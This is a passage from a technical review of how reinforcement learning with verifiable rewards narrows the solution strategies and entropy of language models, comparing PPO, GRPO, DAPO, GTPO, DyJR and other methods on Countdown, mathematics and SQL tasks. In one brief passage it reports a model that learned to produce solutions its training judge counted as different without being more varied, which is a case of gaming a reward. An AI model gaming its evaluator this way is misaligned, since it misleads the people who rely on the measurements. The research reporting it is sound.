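| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

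Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose 5.6-fold and coverage fell by two thirds. (The paper's text gives the rise as more than fiftyfold, which its table contradicts.) In the GRPO run, pass@1 rose 3.5-fold and coverage fell by 43 per cent.

Under PPO, coverage fell from a peak early in training. The untrained model covered only 0.097 of the solutions, slightly less than the final model, because fewer than 3 per cent of its responses had a valid format. Training first taught the model the format, which let it find many more solutions, and then narrowed the range it produced. In 320 samples per puzzle, the average number of correct responses was less than one before training, 16 at step 50 and 91 at step 275. The final model is thus about as varied as the untrained one for an equal number of samples, but far less varied for an equal number of correct responses.

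At step 50 the PPO model solved 91 of the 150 puzzles at least once, and at step 275 it solved 58 of those and no others. On these 58, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 while pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737, so the model found fewer of the possible solutions even though it solved the puzzles much more often. The other 33 puzzles account for slightly more than half of the total fall in coverage. The final model gave no readable answer to any of them in 320 samples per puzzle, and it solved none when Zhou and Li allowed 2,048 attempts per puzzle. Across all puzzles, 29 per cent of its responses contained a readable answer and 28.5 per cent a correct one, so it rarely gave an answer unless it had found a solution. Training allowed responses of 1,024 tokens but the evaluation stopped them at 256, so on some of the 33 puzzles the model may have reached the limit before it could answer.

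In the GRPO run, the share of workable openings that appeared in correct responses fell from 0.932 to 0.571. The entropy of the opening step also fell, from 1.585 to 0.760 nats, but this drop is harder to interpret. These puzzles have at most 2.7 workable openings on average, so the entropy among them could not average more than 1 nat. The initial 1.585 nats must include something else, perhaps openings that lead to wrong answers, which a model should produce less often as it becomes more accurate.

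### Where in the solution the likelihood fell

Zhou and Li then compared the log-probabilities that early and late checkpoints gave to each token in correct solutions written by the solver. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, tokens before the first operator lost an average of 4.50 nats each and later tokens lost 0.28, a ratio of 16. Between steps 25 and 450 of the GRPO run, the losses were 8.08 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of 11.

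The imbalance is smaller for whole solutions because few tokens come before the operator. In the PPO run, the total loss was 8.5 nats before the operator and 3.1 nats after it.

The largest loss at a single position, 7.5 nats, occurred three tokens before the operator. Zhou and Li attribute it to the choice of the first number. But Qwen models write each digit as a separate token, so if the number has two digits, the 7.5-nat loss falls on the token just before the number. The two tokens immediately before the operator lost 1.2 and 0.9 nats, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the operator and the two tokens after it. The loss is still concentrated near the first choice, but much of the 16-fold ratio may reflect a change in how the model introduces a calculation.

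### Supplying an unused opening

To separate the model's ability to start a solution from its ability to finish one, Zhou and Li gave it an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. They tested up to two openings per puzzle, those with the most solutions, and counted how often the model reached a correct solution with that opening.

| Checkpoint | No opening supplied | Opening supplied |
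|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 0.009 | 0.113 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.018 | 0.212 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.104 | 0.188 |

At the end of the PPO run, supplying the opening raised the success rate from 0.018 to 0.212, so the model could finish many routes that it seldom started. But the increase was just as steep at step 50, before most of the narrowing, so it does not show that training made the model start those routes less often. The better evidence is that success after a supplied opening nearly doubled during training while the model's own choice of opening became more concentrated.

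The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. The PPO test used a rewording of the puzzle that the final model solved only 6 per cent of the time without help, compared with 28.5 per cent in the main evaluation. In the GRPO test, which used the model's ordinary prompt, the final checkpoint's success rate nearly doubled.

In a more direct test, Zhou and Li supplied 28 openings that the PPO model had chosen at least 5 per cent of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. The final model succeeded from these openings 53 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent at step 50. It could still finish these routes but had stopped starting them. On a wider set of 276 openings that the final model never chose, it succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. On puzzles with four numbers, where about 1 per cent of the possible continuations work, the success rate after a supplied opening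 was 5 per cent.

Zhou and Li attributed 65.5 per cent of the PPO model's gain in accuracy to better finishing and 34.5 per cent to a different choice of openings. Most of the gain therefore did not require the model to give up any opening.

### Recovering solutions with earlier weights

If the ability to finish a route survives, a change to the final model might bring the route back. Zhou and Li tried several changes on 100 puzzles, with 64 samples each:

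| Change to the final PPO model | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Step-50 predictions mixed in during reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Layers 20 to 28 averaged with their step-50 weights | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Half of the samples taken from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

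Averaging the weights of nine layers with their step-50 values raised coverage by 37 per cent without measurably reducing accuracy. Taking half the samples from the earlier checkpoint recovered more solutions but made a single sample much less reliable.

Zhou and Li conclude that changes aimed at early reasoning are effective and surface changes are not. The table only partly supports this, because asking for a different method raised coverage as much as mixing in earlier predictions did. The gain from averaging weights alone does not show that the recovered solutions came from restored openings, since the averaged layers affect every token.

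### Why rarely sampled routes disappear

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, trace the loss to the small number of responses that each update uses. Their argument is easiest to follow for a model with a separate logit for each whole response. After one gradient step of size η on a group of G responses, the new probability of response y is

π′(y) = π(y) · exp(η · N(y) · A(y) / G) / Z′

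where N(y) is the number of times y appears in the group, A(y) is its normalized reward, and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one. Fan and colleagues give a formula of the same form for the best policy on a single batch with a KL penalty, with the reference in place of π and 1/β in place of η.

A response missing from the group has N(y) = 0, so only Z′ changes its probability. If Z′ is greater than one, every missing response becomes less likely, whether correct or wrong. Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever all the sampled correct responses were more likely beforehand than all the sampled wrong ones, which is typical once a model does well on a problem.

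Suppose two correct responses have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15, and a wrong one has 0.40. A group of four contains the common correct response twice and the wrong one twice. With η = 1, Z′ is 1.13, and the rare correct response falls from 0.15 to 0.13 even though it is correct. In other groups it appears and gains probability. For small steps, these gains and losses average out to the exact gradient, so small groups do not favour the common response on average. But a few unlucky groups make a correct response rarer, so it is sampled less often and has fewer chances to recover.

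Fan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small classifier that had two correct labels for one input. The classifier ended up using only one label with every group size and reward normalization method they tried, and which one it kept was random. Larger groups only delayed the collapse. Training on this input also reduced accuracy on a similar input that the classifier was not trained on, because the two shared parameters.

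Even an exact gradient can suppress an opening that would later have become useful. Zhou and Li show that the gradient for an opening's logit is q · (μ − μ̄), where q is the opening's probability, μ is its success rate and μ̄ is the average success rate over all openings. In the earlier example, method B succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the average is 60 per cent, so training makes B rarer while the model is still bad at finishing it. By the time the model can finish B reliably, it may hardly ever start it, and B's probability then recovers slowly because q is small. The Gibbs target keeps B's probability at 25 per cent or more.

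The PPO run went through the training puzzles only 15 times, with one response per puzzle each time, so an opening with a constant probability of 5 per cent would have gone unsampled on 46 per cent of the puzzles where it could work.

### The first word of a response

The same narrowing can begin before any calculation. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first meaningful token of a response, usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the word problems of GSM8K, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653 and the 20th had 0.000013. The model was right 87.7 per cent of the time when forced to begin with the most likely token and 85.4 per cent when forced to begin with the 20th. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the most likely token was about a thousand to ten million times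 as likely as the 20th, but accuracy with the two tokens never differed by more than 6.3 percentage points.

At small β, the Gibbs target changes the odds between two tokens in proportion to their success rates. For this model, the odds of the most likely first token over the 20th most likely should therefore rise by less than 3 per cent. In GRPO training, however, the probability of the most likely first token climbed steadily. Kim and No suggest that a common first token receives more of the credit for correct responses. This resembles Jin and colleagues' explanation of entropy collapse, but in both cases frequency alone is not enough to explain the effect. Random differences between groups, as in Fan and colleagues' account, could also contribute.

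The proposed remedy, REFT, randomly chooses four of the 20 most likely first tokens for each prompt and divides the group of responses equally among them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, including those for a version that applies the same scheme at the highest-entropy position among the first 64.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.5 | 98.6 |
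| GRPO with varied first tokens (REFT) | 86.3 | 99.4 |
| GRPO with varied tokens at the highest-entropy position | 85.4 | 98.0 |

The differences at pass@64 amount to about ten questions, but they are evidence against the idea that the highest-entropy position is the best place to explore. A model can be confident about its first word even when many continuations are usable. Kim and No found that responses with different first words also differed more in meaning afterwards, though they did not count solution methods.

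### Larger models and other kinds of training

No program can list all the ways to solve an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li replaced the opening with the first complete calculation in each response and measured its entropy over 64 samples per question. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. SimpleRL is the GRPO recipe from the token-swapping experiments, and OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

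| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | First-calculation entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SimpleRL | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.207 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after SimpleRL | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.711 |
| OLMo-3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 |
| OLMo-3 7B after DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 |
| OLMo-3 7B after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 |

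SimpleRL reduced the entropy of the first calculation by 30 per cent in the 7B Qwen model and 41 per cent in the 14B model. Entropy fell even more steeply among correct responses to GSM8K questions, from 0.894 to 0.285 nats at 7B and from 0.970 to 0.300 at 14B, so the models were not merely dropping bad starts. When Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that the base 7B model had used and the trained one had not, the trained model still finished correctly 85 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 71 per cent on MATH500.

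In OLMo-3, the RLVR stage raised pass@1 by 10.5 points and lowered first-calculation entropy by only 10 per cent. Large gains in accuracy therefore do not always come with a large loss of variety in the first calculation. The comparison does not show why OLMo-3 lost so little entropy, because its starting point, data and training settings all differed from those of the Qwen models.

Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown gave the greatest variety of solutions. Zhou and Li trained the GRPO run's starting model on solver-written solutions to 8,000 other puzzles. With four solutions per puzzle, it reached a pass@1 of 0.333 and a coverage of 0.709, compared with 0.429 and 0.268 for the GRPO model. Coverage was 0.471 with one solution per puzzle and 0.766 with eight. Because the solver supplied the variety, the result shows that a small model can learn many solutions at once, but not that fine-tuning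 preserves the solutions it already had.

Zhou and Li then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO for 500 steps, and the token entropy of its responses averaged 0.085 nats over the last 100 steps. They take this as a sign that the narrowing had returned. But they don't report this model's solution coverage, and low token entropy could also mean that its wording had become fixed.

### Comparing the losses with the reference

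Under a pass-or-fail reward, the Gibbs target never makes a correct response less likely than it was under the reference. Fan and colleagues prove the same result and call a policy over-sharpened if it does make a correct response less likely. The PPO run had no Gibbs target, but comparing it with the untrained model can still show whether it lost any of that model's solutions.

The log-probability of the solver-written solutions fell by an average of 11.6 nats between steps 25 and 275, making them about 100,000 times less likely. This drop is not clear evidence of failure because the reference is the untrained model, not the model at step 25. The test also measured only one fixed wording of each solution, so the model could have moved probability to other wordings.

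Counting sampled solutions avoids the problem of wording. The final PPO model failed in all 67,584 attempts at the 33 puzzles it no longer solved, so its average success rate on them is below about 0.00004 with 95 per cent confidence. The untrained model's average over all 150 puzzles was 0.001. If the untrained model could solve these 33 even once in 10,000 attempts, training made correct responses to them less likely. Its success rate on these 33 would show whether this happened, provided that both models had enough tokens to finish.

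One GSM8K question allows a comparison with the real starting model. It asks how many cookies someone baked last year, and can be solved by working backwards from the final number or by setting up an equation. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards in 10 of 64 responses and got the right answer each time, while the SimpleRL version did so in none of its 64. If both models used this method equally often, all ten cases would come from the base model only about once in 1,500 comparisons. But Zhou and Li chose the question as an illustration, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare methods rarer.

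The GRPO run on Countdown is the best candidate for a full test. The run must have used a KL coefficient above zero and given every correct solution the same reward. The test would also require the probability of every listed solution, summed over all its wordings, under both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the final checkpoint. Many samples from each model at temperature 1 without truncation would estimate these probabilities for all but the rarest solutions. The estimates would show whether correct solutions had kept their relative probabilities, as the target requires.

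## Six training methods compared by outcome and solution strategy

A program can list the correct derivations for a Countdown problem, but most mathematics problems have too many to list. Researchers can instead sort sampled responses by whether the answer is right, and then sort the right ones by solution method. Yu and colleagues show that sequence entropy can be split exactly into parts that match this sorting, and they compare six training methods in this way.

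### Splitting entropy by outcome and strategy

Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p. The probability of any correct response is p times its probability among correct responses, so its surprisal is −log p plus its surprisal within that group. The same holds for wrong responses, with 1 − p in place of p. Averaging over all responses gives

H(response) = H(outcome) + p · H(response | correct) + (1 − p) · H(response | wrong)

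where H(outcome) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about success. The split is exact because the checking program always gives the same verdict on the same text.

If every correct response belongs to exactly one solution strategy, the same argument splits the entropy of correct responses:

H(response | correct) = H(strategy | correct) + average of H(response | strategy, correct)

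The first term is the strategy entropy. The second covers differences in wording and layout between responses that use the same strategy. Yu and colleagues add a level in between, which separates right answers with valid reasoning from those with faulty reasoning. They compute strategy entropy only for right answers with valid reasoning.

For example, suppose a policy is right half the time. Its correct responses use two equally likely strategies, each with eight equally likely wordings, and it has 64 equally likely wrong responses. Training then raises its accuracy to 90 per cent. One trained version keeps both strategies with two wordings each, and another keeps one strategy with four wordings. The table shows how much each part contributes to the total, in nats.

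| Policy | Outcome | Wrong responses | Strategy | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 4.16 |
| After, both strategies | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.99 |
| After, one strategy | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.99 |

Sequence entropy falls by more than half in both versions and ends at the same value, but strategy entropy among correct responses stays at 0.69 nats in one version and drops to zero in the other. Even an exact measurement of sequence entropy could not detect this difference in strategy.

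In the version that keeps both strategies, the contribution of strategy rises from 0.35 to 0.62 nats only because correct responses have become more common. The "effective entropy" that *The Illusion of Diversity* adds to the training objective can rise for the same reason. It sums −π log π over only the correct responses, which equals p · H(response | correct) − p log p. If correct responses have 100 nats of entropy among themselves, raising the success rate p from 0.2 to 0.8 increases effective entropy from about 20 nats to about 80. Losing one of two equally likely strategies would then lower it by only about 0.6 nats. The paper acknowledges that effective entropy mixes success rate with diversity, and it measures strategies separately, using equal numbers of correct responses from each model.

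### Why mean token entropy splits differently

Mean token entropy also divides by outcome, but into only two parts:

mean token entropy = p · (mean in correct responses) + (1 − p) · (mean in wrong responses)

Uncertainty about success has no separate term because both group means already include it. Suppose a response is a single token that is right or wrong with equal probability. Each group then contains only one response, so the sequence entropy of 0.69 nats comes entirely from uncertainty about the outcome. The mean token entropy is still 0.69 nats in both groups, so high token entropy in wrong responses doesn't show that those responses are varied.

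The formula also means that the logged average can fall even if the averages for correct and wrong responses stay the same. If wrong responses average 0.30 nats and correct ones 0.20, raising accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent lowers the logged average from 0.26 to 0.22.

### The six methods

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 mathematics problems, in one pass with one random seed. The models wrote eight responses per problem, and the reward depended only on the final answer. All runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Four of the six methods were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.

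The fifth method comes from *EP-GRPO*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). EP-GRPO gives more weight to high-entropy tokens and adds a signal for each token based on how far its probability has moved from the reference policy. This lets it learn from groups in which every response earns the same reward, which made up 59 per cent of the steps in an ordinary GRPO run.

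The sixth method, GTPO (Simoni, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), has no KL penalty and subtracts a multiple of a response's mean token entropy from that response's advantage. For models that start with low entropy, it also discards responses whose mean token entropy exceeds log 2. Some tokens appear at the same position near the beginning or end of both right and wrong responses. GTPO ignores the penalties on these tokens and doubles their reinforcement.

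### Accuracy does not follow entropy

The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token. The average covers MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC23 and Minerva, and pass@64 is for MATH500. Strategy retention compares the trained model's variety of valid strategies with the untrained model's. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | MATH500 | Average of five | pass@64 | Strategy retention |
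|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 48.6 | 23.1 | 92.8 | 100 |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8 | 24.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| 3B, DAPO | 64.4 | 24.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| 3B, Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 27.8 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| 3B, KL-Cov | 62.6 | 23.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| 3B, EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 22.8 | 93.2 | 99.9 |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0 | 24.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| 7B, untrained | 36.0 | 19.5 | 94.8 | 100 |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
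| 7B, DAPO | 77.2 | 33.4 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov (before failure) | 72.8 | 28.6 | – | 93.5 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 68.6 | 35.7 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| 7B, EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 31.0 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0 | 31.4 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

The ranking by accuracy changed with model size and benchmark, and it did not match the ranking by entropy. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. At 7B, KL-Cov had the highest average but the lowest MATH500 score of the trained models. GTPO scored 61.0 per cent on MATH500 at 3B and 71.0 at 7B, even though its entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training.

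Many of these differences are small. One AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, and the trained 3B models differ on MATH500 by at most 22 problems out of 500. With one seed per method, the data are too noisy to rank the methods, but they do show that a model can keep most of its greedy accuracy with almost no token entropy. This is less surprising given that greedy decoding never uses the less likely tokens.

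GTPO also had the lowest pass@64 and the lowest strategy retention at both sizes. In this study, near-zero entropy therefore accompanied a loss of variety, although it was a poor predictor of greedy accuracy. The entropy penalty probably explains part of GTPO's steep fall. GTPO did better in the original experiments, where Simoni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a different set of problems. It reached a pass@64 of 30.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 16.7 per cent for GRPO.

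### Higher token entropy in wrong responses

Yu and colleagues also sampled responses to a fixed set of 200 problems during training. At all 12 endpoints they compared, wrong responses had higher mean token entropy than correct ones. This could reflect problem difficulty, because the wrong responses came mostly from harder problems. They therefore repeated the comparison on problems with at least eight right and eight wrong responses, which left 40 to 57 problems per endpoint. Wrong responses still had higher entropy at all 12 endpoints, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded equality for all but the two GTPO models.

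*REWIND* (2026), a study of how to repair faulty reasoning, found the same pattern when comparing responses to the same question. Wrong responses had higher mean token entropy on 88 per cent of questions, and on 56 per cent of questions it was at least 70 per cent higher. The entropy of wrong responses also tended to be higher on questions the model usually answered correctly. Wrong responses may therefore have fairly low entropy on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

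The pattern is not universal. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on exam questions with images, both directly and through several agent harnesses, which are programs that give a model access to tools. When the model answered directly or used OpenCode, some of its wrong responses were long and low in entropy. With ZeroClaw, wrong responses had higher entropy than correct ones, and with OpenClaw the two groups largely overlapped.

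### How much strategy variety survived

To measure strategy retention, Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct responses by their core method and checked the grouping against human judgements. They then calculated the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the strategy entropy, and divided the trained model's number by the untrained model's. For example, a model that goes from an even split between two strategies (an effective number of 2) to a 75 to 25 split (1.75) has a retention of 88 per cent.

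With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed reference, the Gibbs target preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses, so a policy at its target would have 100 per cent retention. Any real fall below that means the policy is not at its target, regardless of how total entropy changes. For methods without a KL penalty, retention still measures narrowing relative to the untrained model.

Retention was below 100 per cent in every trained model, ranging from 83.7 to 99.9 per cent at 3B and from 85.9 to 96.2 per cent at 7B. EP-GRPO's 99.9 per cent is practically no change. These figures may be slightly too high unless the comparison uses equal numbers of correct responses, because an untrained model usually gives fewer of them and small samples tend to underestimate entropy.

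A model can have a high ratio and still lose some of its original strategies. If it switches from an even mix of methods A and B to an even mix of B and C, the ratio is 100 per cent even though A has gone. *EliteReplay* (2026) instead measures the share of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces, which is 50 per cent in this case. A strategy counts as retained if it appears at least once in the samples, even if it has become much rarer.

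Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, ran an independent check on the same base models. They had GPT-5.2 group 16 correct solutions per problem by approach, then counted the approaches. After GRPO, the average number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79 (22 per cent) at 3B and from 1.96 to 1.76 (10 per cent) at 7B. The drop at 3B is much larger than the 6 per cent that Yu and colleagues measured for GRPO. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues selected problems with at least three workable approaches, where there is more variety to lose.

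To check the judge's groupings, the researchers had two people label each of 80 pairs of solutions as using the same approach or different ones. The two people agreed on 64 pairs, and the judge's label differed from theirs on two of those. The researchers settled on a label themselves for the other 16, and the judge's label differed from it on 10. The judge is therefore reliable for clear cases, but small differences in average strategy counts may depend on how different two solutions must be for the judge to count them as separate approaches.

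Lee and colleagues also tested DIVER, a training method that rewards variety in text or in equations. With the reward for varied text, the 3B model averaged 1.52 approaches, fewer than with plain GRPO. Strategy variety fell while textual diversity rose, and 81 per cent of that rise came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. Directly rewarding the number of approaches also failed. The model learned to produce solutions that the judge used in training classed as different, but a second judge counted fewer approaches than after GRPO.

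### Strategy retention and pass@64

Trained models with higher strategy retention tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B, but these figures come from only six models at 3B and five at 7B, where the failed Clip-Cov run has no pass@64. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly by chance once in 120 times. The 3B and 7B results are also not fully independent, because the same methods appear at both sizes.

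GTPO, which is last on both measures, accounts for part of the relationship. Without it, the correlation at 3B falls to 0.67, and the remaining five models differ in pass@64 by only 12 problems out of 500. At 7B, the two measures still rank the models in the same order, but only four models are left.

It is also unclear why retention should affect pass@64. Losing one method on a problem that the model still solves easily does not change it. Strategy entropy requires several correct responses per problem, so it comes mostly from problems that the model solves fairly often, whereas differences in pass@64, when it is above 90 per cent, come from the hardest problems. A general narrowing of the policy could affect both measures without one causing the other. Yu and colleagues describe the association as exploratory.

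The relationship is much weaker in Lee and colleagues' data. Across their four models trained with GRPO or a method that rewards diversity, the rank correlation between the number of approaches and pass@32 is 0.2 at 3B and 0.4 at 7B. The untrained 3B model used the most approaches and had the lowest pass@32. However, they counted approaches on one set of problems and measured pass@32 on another.

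### A breakdown that retention did not predict

The 7B Clip-Cov run is the one mentioned earlier whose accuracy fell to almost zero within 400 steps. The fall came after step 3,600, for which Yu and colleagues report a MATH500 score of 60.8 per cent in their text but 72.8 per cent in their results table. Accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

The logs showed the breakdown in response length, the share of properly marked final answers and the lack of reward differences within groups, but strategy retention did not reveal it. At step 3,600, retention was 93.5 per cent, the second highest of the trained 7B models. Yu and colleagues conclude that developers should read entropy alongside response length, reward variance and whether responses finish properly.

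Mean token entropy was a useful signal in another kind of breakdown. When Simoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO at β = 0.04, the reward for correct formatting began to fall around step 750. Entropy rose sharply at the same time, but the KL divergence from the reference hardly moved until about step 1,200. They call this "policy collapse", which differs from entropy collapse because entropy rises instead of falling.

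### Five ways of writing a database query

Judging whether two solutions share a strategy is easier if the researchers choose the strategies in advance. *DyJR* (2026) does this for a task in which the model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model five protocols:

- dividing the question into smaller ones
- planning the query first
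- reasoning directly, step by step
- imitating responses from DeepSeek-R1
- imitating responses from GPT-4o

Each protocol began with its own fixed phrase, so a program could identify it without a judge. The researchers sampled 32 responses to every test question. Before reinforcement learning, the responses to about 80 per cent of the questions included all five protocols. After GRPO, the responses to 95 per cent of the questions included only one.

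These percentages are shares of questions, not responses, so they show a loss of variety within each question. The model may still have used different protocols for different questions. The loss was severe, because for 95 per cent of questions to show only one protocol, the other protocols would need a combined probability of about 0.2 per cent, assuming that probability was the same on every question.

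Differences in accuracy between protocols could justify some narrowing, since the count includes wrong responses. But a Gibbs target would narrow the choice much less. At small β, it scales each protocol's initial probability by its success rate relative to the average. A protocol that started at 20 per cent and was right half as often as the average would fall to 10 per cent, and would still appear in 97 per cent of sets of 32 responses. The GRPO runs in *DyJR* had no KL penalty and thus no such target.

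An even choice among five protocols adds only 0.003 nats to the mean token entropy of a 500-token response, so the logged entropy curve would barely drop if the model stopped varying its protocol.

The paper's own method, also called DyJR, stores recent successful responses and penalizes the model for making them much less likely. After this training, at least two of the five protocols appeared on 89 per cent of questions, but all five seldom did.

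*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also avoids using a judge, by choosing tasks in which the checking program identifies the model's solution. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid solutions, GRPO made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate but left one solution dominant. A version that stored one example of each solution and trained equally on all of them increased both accuracy and variety.

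### A token-entropy bonus in mathematics

In a separate experiment, *DyJR* tested whether an ordinary token-entropy bonus improves the mathematical reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Base, measured by average accuracy on six benchmarks. Plain GRPO scored 29.8 per cent, averaged over three runs, and a single run with the bonus scored 29.7. A bonus that changed during training scored 30.3, and the DyJR method 34.1.

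The experiment tested the fixed bonus at only one strength, which the paper does not report, and another might have worked better. The researchers also did not count strategies after training with the bonus, so it may have preserved some variety without improving accuracy. Such a bonus usually follows only part of the gradient of sequence entropy, and it rewards uncertainty about wording as much as uncertainty about method.

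Strategy counts are available for the untrained model, GRPO and DyJR. Each model wrote 16 solutions to each of 50 problems, and GPT-5.6-sol grouped the solutions by mathematical method.

| Model | Problems with two or more strategies | Average strategies per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 2.6 |
| GRPO | 12% | 1.3 |
| DyJR | 58% | 2.2 |

The average halved under GRPO, a far larger loss than Yu and colleagues found. Part of the gap arises because the judge also counted coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, which a model should use less as it improves. The GRPO run in *DyJR* was also much longer, generating about 980,000 responses, roughly 15 times the 64,000 in a run by Yu and colleagues. Strategy retention of around 90 per cent after one pass through 8,000 problems may therefore be a poor guide to retention after a long run.
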